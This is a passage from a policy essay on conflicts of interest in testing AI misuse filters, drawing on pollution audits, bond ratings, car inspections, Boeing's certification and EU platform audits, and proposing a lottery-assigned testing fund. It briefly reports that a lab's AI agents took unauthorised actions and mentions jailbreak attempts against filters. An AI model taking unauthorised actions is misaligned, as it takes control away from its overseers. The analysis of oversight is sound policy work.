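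The company has also assigned more staff to safety work. It doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that by November it had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company had also paused some training and cybersecurity tests after its agents took unauthorised actions, although that is a different problem from misuse by customers.

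Amodei's statement gives no figure for the standard that the classifiers failed to meet, so outsiders can't tell how far short they fell, or whether they will have improved enough when the releases resume. A published target would make it harder for Anthropic to end the pause early if a rival launched something better.

It is also unclear how much the caution cost Anthropic. The company had just raised $81 billion in its stock-market listing, and its shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement. Investors may have approved of the delay or expected it to be short. They may also have been reacting to weekend rumours, which the company had not confirmed, that Anthropic had found a new way to defeat encryption.

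Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is compelled to act by events, as it was by the export controls in June. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the essay a step in the right direction but wanted a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible.

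### How a lab can gain from strictness

A lab can profit from a strict filter even when no government requires one. For example, a broad biology filter allowed Fable 5 to be released early, when the realistic alternative was a later launch rather than a launch with a looser filter.

Strictness can also help a company recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company's hiring, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job. But if Amodei is even partly right, competition for staff works against the pressure to loosen filters to win customers.

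The leading company has another reason to favour limits that bind everyone, because they may help preserve its lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made a related objection to an earlier essay in which Amodei called for a slower pace. Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to go public, and Karpf argued that such a company should not be trusted to police its own industry, even if its concern was sincere.

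A strict general filter makes the less restricted version of a model more valuable. Claude Security, Anthropic's product for finding and repairing software weaknesses, runs on Mythos 5.1. If a rival builds a similar product on Fable 5.1, a weaker model handles some kinds of scanning unless the rival passes Anthropic's vetting. This arrangement has a good safety reason, because a product that only suggests repairs is harder to misuse than the model behind it. But it also lets Anthropic decide which of its security competitors may use its best model.

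## Does a judge paid by the judged become lenient?

Meta, the Pentagon and Anthropic each changed several things at once while adjusting their filters, so their cases rarely show how much of the result came from money or competition. Researchers have come closer to isolating these effects in older industries, where companies have long chosen and paid the people who check them. The laboratory experiments on auditors used an imaginary client, but pollution audits, bond ratings and car inspections involve real clients and fees.

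### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, factories there that could pollute heavily have had to hire a private auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's air and water, and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and negotiates the fee. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, but it trusted the reports so little that it hardly reviewed them.

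Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with this regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The 240 plants in the control group went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
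- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900).
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

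Near the end, the colleges also took repeat readings at some control plants, which showed how ordinary audits worked. Control plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that should have cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile factory, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements. The table gives the results for suspended particles, an air pollutant that harms health.

| Reading at control plants | Auditors | Repeat visits |
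|---|---|---|
| Just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 19% |
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |

Readings can cluster just below a limit for innocent reasons. A factory may clean its smoke just enough to comply, or officials may have set the limit at a level that most factories can just meet. But in either case, the repeat readings would have clustered there too. An auditor who invents a number has good reason to choose one slightly under the limit, because it clears the client without the expense of taking a measurement.

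Across all pollutants, ordinary auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement, in which the researchers assigned and paid the auditors, cut these false reports by about 80%. Some firms audited plants under both arrangements at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. So the improvement can't have come only from more honest firms joining the scheme.

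The plants with the new arrangement also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than at the control plants about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from accurate reports, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings many times over the limit.

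The experiment shows that the package worked, but not which parts were responsible. Every plant in the treatment group got all the changes, and 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. The changes also depend on each other. A central pool does little if factories can still pick the most lenient auditor, and without repeat visits an auditor could have kept the higher fee and gone on inventing numbers.

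In Gujarat, reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, although the researchers did not randomise its timing. Auditors at control plants also became more accurate after a repeat visit, even though the factory was still paying them. Surprise checks may therefore explain much of the improvement, so the Gujarat results do not prove that the judged must not pay the judge.

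AI labs usually choose the outside companies that test their models, as the control plants in Gujarat chose their auditors. The Gujarat result applies best to filters whose mistakes a second person can measure. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutants with the same equipment. A reviewer can similarly recheck a sample of scam ads, because victims and banks eventually learn which advertisers were frauds.

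The clustering itself is harder to use as a warning sign for AI labs. Duflo and colleagues could see the pattern because they had readings from many plants. A few labs that each release a few models a year produce too little data to show whether a lab keeps reporting danger scores slightly below the level at which it would have to add safeguards.

### Who pays for a bond rating

When a company borrows money by selling bonds, a rating agency grades how likely it is to repay, and a better grade means a lower interest rate. Investors used to pay for these ratings. Moody's started charging the borrowers in 1970, and its rival S&P did the same in July 1974. For about four years, both agencies rated the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the borrowers.

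*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged borrowers. After S&P switched to charging borrowers, its ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, and the gap disappeared. The rise saved the average borrower about 0.1 percentage points in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974.

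A general change in the bond market would not explain this, because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably earned it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) gives a more favourable account of the same switch. Agencies that charged borrowers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, and their more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits. The proposed explanation is that companies share more private information with an agency they have hired. If so, S&P's earlier ratings might have been too low, and Jiang and colleagues' comparison with Moody's ratings could not rule this out. Both accounts could be partly right, since an agency can learn more about a client and still rate it too generously.

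AI evaluators face the same tradeoff. A tester hired by the lab may get to see an unreleased model, its classifiers and its logs, while an independent critic has to work from the finished product. The critic has less reason to be lenient but may miss more.

Changing who pays may only change whom the judge favours. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that ratings paid for by investors are likely to favour the position the client holds, although scrutiny from sophisticated investors can counteract this. A judge can also favour its owners' interests. Zhou (2015) found that from 2001 to 2010 Moody's was more favourable than S&P to important companies in which Moody's two largest shareholders had invested. An AI evaluator that takes no fees from a lab could have a similar conflict if the same investors own part of both.

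Removing the incentive may also come too late. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) examines what happened when sales of bonds backed by risky American mortgages fell from $509 billion in 2006 to almost nothing in 2008. S&P could no longer win new fees by giving issuers generous ratings. Yet in April 2008 it still rated as relatively safe 96 of the 292 bonds that analysts at the bank UBS expected to lose money.

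Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts had lost the skill to judge credit after decades of not needing it. Other explanations are possible, such as reluctance to admit earlier mistakes, and Lucas had published the UBS forecast himself. But market prices implied an equally bad outlook. A company that has saved money on its reviewers for years could likewise be unable to run a strict filter well, even after it stops profiting from a loose one.

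### Car inspections in New York

Drivers in New York State have to get their cars' emissions tested, mostly at private garages. The state fixes the price of the test, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing their cars and then have a better chance of selling them repairs. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return to that garage the next year.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for the neighbourhood and the car's model, age and mileage. Since 93% of cars passed anyway, an extra competitor meant that about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The first competitor had roughly three times that effect.

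This was not an experiment, and stations in crowded areas may differ in other ways. But several details point to competition for customers:

| Group | Effect of more competitors nearby |
|---|---|
| 442 stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles | No rise in pass rates |
| Luxury cars, whose owners switch garages less often | Close to none |
| Stations in their first year | A much larger rise than at established stations |
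| Cars from 1996–2000, whose test is easier to cheat | A rise of about 0.25 points per competitor |
| Cars from 2001 onwards, with a stricter test | Close to none |

The comparison by age of car is encouraging because a test that was harder to manipulate removed nearly all of the effect of competition, even though customers were still paying and could still go elsewhere. Stricter tests can have drawbacks, though. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, point out that discretion lets an inspector retest a marginal car until it passes, but may also prevent some false positives.

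AI customers can shop for leniency more easily than drivers can, by putting the same question to several models and seeing which ones answer. But labs also compete on price, speed and ability, so leniency probably matters less to them than to a garage with a fixed price. The pattern among new stations may not hold for AI labs. xAI fits it, as a latecomer that sold sexual content as a feature, but Meta is an established company and was looser with Chinese advertisers than TikTok was.

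Competition can also make companies more careful. According to *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023), firms under competitive pressure tend to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries, and competition deters misconduct. The effect of competition may depend on who gets hurt. A company loses money when its own workers are injured, but the owner of a dirty car wants a false pass on the emissions test because other people breathe most of the fumes. If so, competition should improve filters that protect paying customers and weaken those that protect strangers.

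### When reputation keeps a paid judge honest

Even in Gujarat's ordinary market, where factories hired their own auditors, some auditors told the truth. In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms working in this market. Fifteen underreported pollution on average, but the underreporting was clear for only seven, and the best firms showed no bias.

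An audit firm at the 75th percentile of accuracy also earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, though with so few firms this could be chance. Factories that used the more accurate firm faced about 22% fewer costly penalties. The most likely explanation is that relatively clean factories hired trustworthy auditors to show the regulator that they were clean. The head of the regulator said the agency knew which auditors were good.

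Reputation also appears to influence rating agencies. According to *The Information Value of Credit Rating Reports*, the tone of S&P's written reports is more consistent with trying to build a reputation than with trying to please the companies it rates, and investors worry too much about the conflict of interest.

A judge can profit from honesty in this way only if someone with power can recognise an accurate report and rewards it. A lab with a good filter might hire a demanding tester to convince a government or a large customer that the filter works. A lab with a weak filter would have no reason to hire one, and most users can't tell a demanding tester from a lenient one.

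### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Many AI filters have no outside judge, because the builder's own staff set and test them. Aviation has long had a similar arrangement. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, lets some of a manufacturer's employees certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf, though the manufacturer still pays their salaries.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor. Boeing had a commercial reason to play down the program, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the new model.

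The US House transportation committee's final report on the MAX, published in September 2020, describes a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function could lead to more certification work and training. They decided to present it outside the company as an extension of an existing system, and an employee who represented the FAA agreed. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of employees in that role who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

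In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities also found signs of undue pressure and said the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it properly.

These inquiries show how the conflict of interest worked, but they can't establish how much it contributed, because there was no similar, independently certified plane for comparison. The FAA's own staff also misjudged the danger. After the first crash, an agency analysis estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if the problem wasn't fixed. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In defence of delegation, air travel had become much safer over the decades in which the FAA relied on it, and the agency would struggle to hire enough engineers to do all the work itself.

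Several things have changed since the crashes:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | The FAA takes over the final safety certificate for each new MAX |
| December 2020 | Congress requires the FAA to approve the employees who act for it, and makes interfering with them punishable |
| February 2024 | An expert panel finds that Boeing has given these employees more protection, but that retaliation is still possible through pay and furlough rankings |
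| September 2025 | The FAA lets Boeing issue some final certificates again, in alternate weeks |

The panel's finding applies to AI labs too, because a safety team can have its own manager and still depend on the company for pay and promotion. In one respect, most labs' testers are in a weaker position than Boeing's, because they have no formal duty to a regulator. Alternating weeks also let the FAA compare its inspections with Boeing's, but few outsiders can make that comparison for an AI filter.

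Separation inside a company may still help. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang (2011), who studied a single rating agency where one team rated complex debt products for clients and another monitored the ratings afterwards. The monitoring team was more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Distance from the sale seems to have mattered even though both teams worked for the same company.

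### Millions of decisions from one setting

A garage decides about one car at a time, but an automated filter applies the same setting to everything until someone changes it. Customer pressure therefore acts on a few decisions with very large effects, such as the threshold, the definition of a violation and the exemption list. If a filter stops a million fraudulent ads a day, letting 1% of them through adds 10,000 a day. In New York, inspectors at thousands of stations would have to make separate decisions to produce the same fall in strictness. The New York estimate averages over all those stations, so we can't use it to predict how far one company will move its threshold.

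Automation also makes leniency easier to prove. Anyone with access to an old version of a filter can run the same sample through it again, whereas a garage can't retest a car as it was before repairs. But this doesn't help with decisions the company leaves to people, such as the delayed reviews for Meta's Chinese agencies.

A bigger obstacle is that many of the harms have no agreed measure. Gujarat's law sets its particle limit in milligrams, and a bond eventually defaults or doesn't. But reviewers who define hate speech differently can reach different totals without any of them being lenient. Years may pass without a biological attack whether a lab's filter is strict or loose, so the absence of attacks can't show which kind the lab has. In these areas, the studies of paid judges give good reason to suspect errors in the builder's favour, but no way to estimate their size.

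## Who other than the builder could set or test the filter?

A checker who earns nothing from a loose filter can still depend on the builder in other ways. Five questions bring most of them out:

- Who chooses the checker?
- Who pays?
- Who supplies the data?
- Who can change the threshold?
- What follows a bad result?

The pollution audit experiment in Gujarat changed the answers to the first three questions, because factories no longer chose or paid their auditors and repeat visits provided independent readings.

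### Separations inside the company

The easiest changes to make are inside the builder's own organisation. Before a launch, a company can write down the highest false negative and false positive rates it will accept. Suppose it sets a limit of 2% for false negatives, and the measured rate is 2.6%. Staff who want to launch then have to argue for breaking a rule. Without the written limit, they would only have to argue that 2.6% is low enough, when everyone knows what a delay would cost.

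The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. A company then has to describe the next level of danger before it has a product to sell at that level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies, quotes the requirement.

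After launch, the dated log that helps a builder detect drift should also cover the exemption list, and record the reason for each change and its expected effect on both kinds of error. The growth team should be able to contribute, because it hears from blocked customers and may know about false positives the safety team has missed, but it should not have a veto. Meta's ad-growth staff had something close to a veto when the safety team wanted to be sure they would not object to closing accounts full of banned ads.

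Someone also has to enforce these rules. A risk officer whose pay doesn't depend on sales could have the power to stop a launch. Internal auditors could compare the log with the settings the filter actually used, and report to the board rather than to the executive whose product they are checking.

Few AI companies promise anything like this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%.

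| Safeguard | Scores of the twelve companies | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | Median of 0% | Anthropic, 75% |
| Management committee for risk | Median of 0% | G42, 90% |
| Internal audit | Seven companies at 0% | Microsoft, 50% |
| Promise not to interfere with outside findings | All at 0% | None |

These scores are based on what companies wrote in their policies, which may differ from what they do. A company may have a capable risk officer whom its policy doesn't mention, and a company with less advanced models may find it easy to publish an ambitious policy. Some of the same researchers had also helped write the framework behind the criteria. But banking and aviation have long had risk officers and internal auditors, so if AI companies lack them, it isn't because the roles are new. METR found some form of accountability in all twelve policies, which is compatible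 with these scores because METR recorded only whether a policy included the element, while Stelling and colleagues also scored how firm and specific it was.

Stelling and colleagues also found companies weakening their promises without saying why. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" in several places. Google DeepMind's policy had named three internal councils, but the next version mentioned only an "appropriate governance function". The companies might have had good reasons for these changes, but neither published any. An updated version of the study contrasts this with Anthropic, which explained at length why it was giving up its promise to pause.

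Internal separation is limited because the company still pays everyone involved. OpenAI's board has a safety committee and can reverse management's decisions, which earned the company a score of 90% for board oversight. But the directors also have to worry about OpenAI's revenue.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta went further than most companies when it created the Oversight Board. It funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back money it has already given, but it can still decide how much to give next.

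Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its policy recommendations. By December 2025, Meta had responded to 326 of these recommendations, according to the *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* on Meta's website (Turner, 2026). It carried out about 75% of those from 2020 to 2025, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. That is a good record for a body with so little formal power, though the percentage gives a clearer notice to users the same weight as a change to the exemption list.

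The Board also depends on Meta for much of its information, as it discovered when a newspaper revealed the size of the cross-check list. A board can't learn from selected cases how often the filter fails overall.

Meta could shrink the Oversight Board by cutting its funding, without telling it what to decide, and that funding has become less certain. The Board's co-chair Paolo Carozza announced in 2026 that Meta would fund it through 2028 (*Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). MediaPost, citing Reuters, put the new sum at $13 million, whereas Meta had earlier promised at least $30 million a year for three years. In May, Quartz reported that Meta had transferred only half of the $13 million for 2028 while talks about the Board's future continued. The Board was still active in October, when its co-chairs issued a public statement on protecting elections, prompted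 partly by Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account (Co-chairs of the Oversight Board, 2026).

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The company must give the auditor access to its data and premises and must not try to influence the audit. If the result is not "positive", the company has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will follow the auditor's advice or why it won't.

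The company still chooses its auditor. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, objected to calling such audits independent when the platforms contract and pay for them. The Counter Extremism Project (2021) proposed three protections while the law was still a draft, and the final law includes versions of two. Auditors can't sell related services to the platform in the year before or after an audit, and they can't audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. The law omits the third, an industry-wide fund to pay the auditors, which would have been the closest to Gujarat's central pool.

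X's audits show why the choice of auditor matters. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, concluded that X had failed in parts of its duty to assess and reduce the risks its service creates. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that no other auditor gave a negative opinion on those duties in the first round. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the European Commission's open investigation and the chance that the Commission might read the law differently. X then hired BDO, which withheld an opinion on the duties under investigation. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to do this.

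Changing auditors is not suspicious in itself, and some other European audit rules require it. But only two of the nineteen companies in the first two rounds changed theirs, and X could have predicted from BDO's membership that BDO would give no opinion on the disputed duties. FTI's work for Pornhub is more encouraging. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how, in the round published in late 2026, FTI rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub still refused to introduce site-wide age checks.

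Auditors do criticise their clients on narrower duties. Nearly every audit report under the Digital Services Act (DSA) in 2024 included at least one negative conclusion, according to the Dutch magazine Compact. KPMG, which carries out some of these audits, reports in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) that negative opinions fell from 11% to 6% of the total in the second round, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. Platforms may have improved after the first round, or auditors may have become more lenient. A second measurement could distinguish between these explanations in Gujarat, but nobody repeats the DSA audits.

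The auditors' methods also suit filters poorly. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors mainly inspected documents, interviewed staff and watched procedures, which are methods from financial auditing. Unlike an approval procedure, which will probably work tomorrow if it works today, a classifier can behave differently after every retraining.

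A company's own account of its system can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain test accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who only confirmed that TikTok gives explanations would have missed this error. Solarova and colleagues recommend simulating users and recording what the system does, though they acknowledge that small choices, such as how long each session lasts, can change the result.

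These audits will soon cover ChatGPT. The Commission designated it as a very large search engine in 2026, and OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

### Governments and licensed testers

A government institute doesn't need fees from the lab, which removes one of the main reasons to be lenient. Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI both tested Fable 5's filters. The British team made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which suggests that it was not lenient. But the public learned about both tests largely from Anthropic, which could choose what to report.

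California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Because each company writes its own framework, it has a reason to make the rules vague. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI defended itself partly by calling the wording of its own framework ambiguous. The EU's code of practice has stricter requirements for what a framework must contain, but signing it is voluntary.

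Governments could also license private companies to test filters and let each lab pick one. This would bring in more specialists than a government can hire, and the licensing body could withdraw a careless tester's licence. New York licenses private garages to inspect cars, and competition for customers seems to have made the garages more lenient. Licensing alone probably wouldn't prevent the same leniency in AI testing if labs could choose their testers.

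The table applies the five questions to each arrangement. The last row is a proposal that the rest of this section explains.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker? | Who pays? | Who supplies the data? | Who can change the threshold? | What follows a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk officer and internal audit | The company | The company | The company | The company | Management or the board decides |
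| Oversight Board | Meta created it | Meta, through a trust | Mostly Meta | Meta | Meta must obey rulings on single posts but can reject other advice |
| DSA audit | The platform | The platform | Mostly the platform | The platform | The platform follows the advice or explains why not |
| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | The lab, plus the institute's own attacks | The lab | Advice, unless the government restricts the model |
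| EU code of practice | The EU | Taxpayers | The lab | The lab | The lab may no longer be able to use the code to show that it obeys the AI Act |
| California's law | The state | Taxpayers | The lab | The lab | A possible fine for breaking its own framework |
| Licensed private testers | The lab, from an approved list | The lab | The lab and the tester | The lab | The licensing rules decide |
| Pooled random test | A lottery | All labs, through a fund | The testers | The lab, within a public limit | The lab restores the last version that passed |

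### What Meta did with Japan's searches

A company that controls what inspectors see can mislead even a government that chooses and pays them. In 2024, Japanese regulators were angry about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, including fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser, according to internal documents reported by Reuters.

The regulators had been checking Meta's progress by searching its Ad Library, a public database with keyword search. Meta introduced the library in 2018, after foreigners posing as Americans had bought political ads. Meta's staff realised that the regulators were treating these searches as a "simple test" of how well the company fought scams.

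The staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used most to find fraudulent ads. Then they ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted fraudulent-looking ads from both the library and Meta's platforms. They wrote that they wanted to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months, the searches turned up fewer than 100 scam ads a week, and none on the last four days of the effort.

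A prominent member of Japan's ruling party told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Meta's staff cited his remark as a sign of success. Japan did not introduce the verification rule, but the documents can't show that the clean-up was the reason.

Meta then added the method to what staff called a "general global playbook", and used it in markets including the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. Staff built a list of keywords for each country to imitate the searches that regulators might run. Meta also changed the library so that searches showed only active ads by default. When an ad appeared in a new search, Meta's systems checked it again for violations. Managers considered removing the keyword search, but decided against it because they expected regulators to object.

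Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called it "disingenuous" to suggest that removing scam ads from the library was misleading. He said that the ads disappeared from Meta's platforms too, that fewer scams in the library mean fewer on the platform, and that user reports of scams had halved in a year. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the practice "regulatory theater".

Stone is right that each deletion protected someone. But the number of scams in a search is a good guide to the number on the platform only if Meta removes them equally well everywhere. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' searches find 400 of them. If staff delete exactly those 400, the regulators' count falls to zero, but 9,600 scams, 96% of the total, are still running. Searching the library also triggered the second check, so the search results became cleaner than the rest of the platform.

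A checker needs its own random sample, drawn from the full record of ads that users have already seen, so that the company can't clean up the sample beforehand. The sample should be weighted by views, so that an ad a million people saw is more likely to be included than one ten people saw. Auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act already have a right to the data they would need. A panel of volunteers who let the checker record the ads on their screens would provide a second source, in case the company's record is incomplete.

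### A Gujarat-style test for a misuse filter

AI labs present a harder sampling problem, because truly dangerous requests are rare. A random sample of 10,000 conversations might contain none. It would still be useful for estimating false positives, but for false negatives the testers would have to write dangerous requests themselves. A test along the lines of the Gujarat experiment might work as follows:

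1. Every large lab pays into a common fund, according to a formula that doesn't depend on its results.
2. A lottery assigns a qualified testing company to each new model and to each major change to a filter.
3. The tester sends in requests that the lab has never seen, some dangerous and some harmless, through accounts that look like ordinary customers'.
4. A second tester repeats a random fifth of the requests without knowing the first tester's results, and testers whose results hold up earn more.
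5. The fund publishes the rates of both false negatives and false positives, along with the version of the filter.

Suppose the tester sends 1,000 dangerous requests, of which the filter misses 20, and 10,000 harmless ones, of which it blocks 300. The tester would publish a false negative rate of 2%, with a margin of error from about 1.3% to 3.1%, and a false positive rate of 3%, give or take 0.3 points. These figures would be precise enough to reveal changes that a fall in total blocking can hide, such as a rise in the false negative rate from 1% to 10%.

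The repeat tests would make cheating risky. If the first tester reported 30 misses as successful blocks, the chance that the repeat tests would include none of them is about 0.1%. The comparison would also be more reliable than in Gujarat, where a factory's smoke changed between visits, because the same version of a classifier normally gives the same request the same score. A filter that also reads the model's answers is less predictable, so the testers would need to send some requests several times.

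The testers use ordinary-looking accounts because of what happened in Japan. If a lab could recognise the testers, it could apply a stricter filter to them than to everyone else. It could also store their requests and train the filter to catch those in particular, so the testers would have to retire each dangerous request after a few uses.

Publishing test results would not by itself stop a lab from running a bad filter. For the most serious categories, such as biological weapons, a regulator could set a maximum miss rate and require a lab that exceeds it to restore the last version that passed. The lab could still choose any threshold within that limit. For milder harms, it might be enough to let customers and the press see the results.

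The lottery would do less here than it did in India, where researchers had 473 factories and could measure whether the new system worked. There are only a handful of labs, so nobody could be sure that random assignment had made testers more honest. It would still stop a lab from replacing FTI with BDO.

### Would the test do more harm than good?

A lab's own staff usually know a model's weaknesses best, and a tester chosen by lottery may know much less. Bond ratings support this worry, since agencies that charged borrowers seem to have learned more about them. But a lab could tell the testers its rules, its suspicions and the attacks it has already tried without choosing the test cases or grading the results. The bigger difficulty is that few people understand both dangerous biology and how to get past a classifier. Many of them may hope to work for a lab one day, and a lottery wouldn't change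 that. A rule like the DSA's, which bars auditors from selling related services to the same company for a year before and after an audit, would remove some of the temptation to please the lab.

The danger of leaks is more serious. A collection of requests that reliably get past the filters would be valuable to the people the filters are meant to stop. The fund could divide the collection among several testers and publish the error rates without the requests. For many requests, a tester needs to know only whether the filter fired and can discard the answer. That doesn't work when someone has to judge whether the answer would have helped an attacker. For biological and nuclear weapons, a government institute with secure premises and cleared staff may therefore be better, even though the lottery would then have only one entrant. An institute could still have a second team repeat part of the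 work.

Testing also takes time. A required two-week wait before loosening a filter would have left patients and biology students with the old version of Fable 5's biology filter for two weeks longer. A lab could be allowed to tighten a filter at once but loosen it only after testing. On its own, this rule would slowly make filters too strict, because hasty tightening would take effect immediately while corrections waited for tests. A deadline would help. If the tester had not finished within, say, ten working days, the lab could loosen the filter and publish the result later. Running thousands of prepared requests takes hours, so most of the wait would be for people trying to find new attacks.

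Outsiders may prefer to block too much. A tester who would be named in the news after an attack gains little from making it easier for a student to get a biology answer. Pornhub argued that site-wide age checks would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk, and FTI rejected the argument. FTI may have been right, but a checker who isn't harmed by strictness can too easily dismiss the harm it does to others. The proposed testers would therefore measure both wrongful blocks and misses, and let the lab set the threshold within the public limit. Their bonus would depend on how accurate their measurements were, not on how many misses they found.

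Governments are the hardest party to keep at a distance, because someone has to collect the money and license the testers. A government can want a looser filter for itself while demanding stricter ones for the public or for its critics' speech. The Pentagon, for example, punished Anthropic for refusing to drop two of its restrictions. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, recommended moving enforcement of the Digital Services Act from the European Commission to an independent EU agency, but thought a similar separation might not suit the AI Act for now.

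Formal independence would not protect an agency from a determined government. Several governments could finance the fund together, which would make it harder for any one of them to pressure the testers by withholding money. The fund could also publish each result on a fixed date, before any government or lab has time to ask for changes. Models built for the military would probably remain outside the scheme, since few armies would let a company chosen by lottery test the systems they use in war.

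## Can liability make a permissive filter unprofitable?

Independent tests can reveal how much a filter misses, but the builder may still earn more from a permissive one. Liability lets the builder set the threshold but makes the builder pay for some of the harm from false negatives. This can change the filter only if the payments are large enough and fall when the filter misses less.

The fines that Meta expected for scam ads met neither condition. The company considered them certain and expected to pay up to $1 billion, according to internal documents in the Reuters articles that the Pulitzer Prizes republished. But every six months it earned $3.5 billion from scam ads with a higher legal risk, such as those that impersonated a brand or a public figure. According to a November 2024 document, this revenue almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads".

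That comparison overstates what Meta gained, because other advertisers would have bought much of the space. If they had replaced nine-tenths of the income, blocking these ads would have cost Meta $700 million a year, and a yearly fine of $1 billion would have exceeded that loss. But even a much larger fine gives a company little reason to block more ads if it has to pay regardless. If it will owe $5 billion whether it stops half of the scam ads or nearly all of them, stopping more reduces its revenue without reducing the fine.

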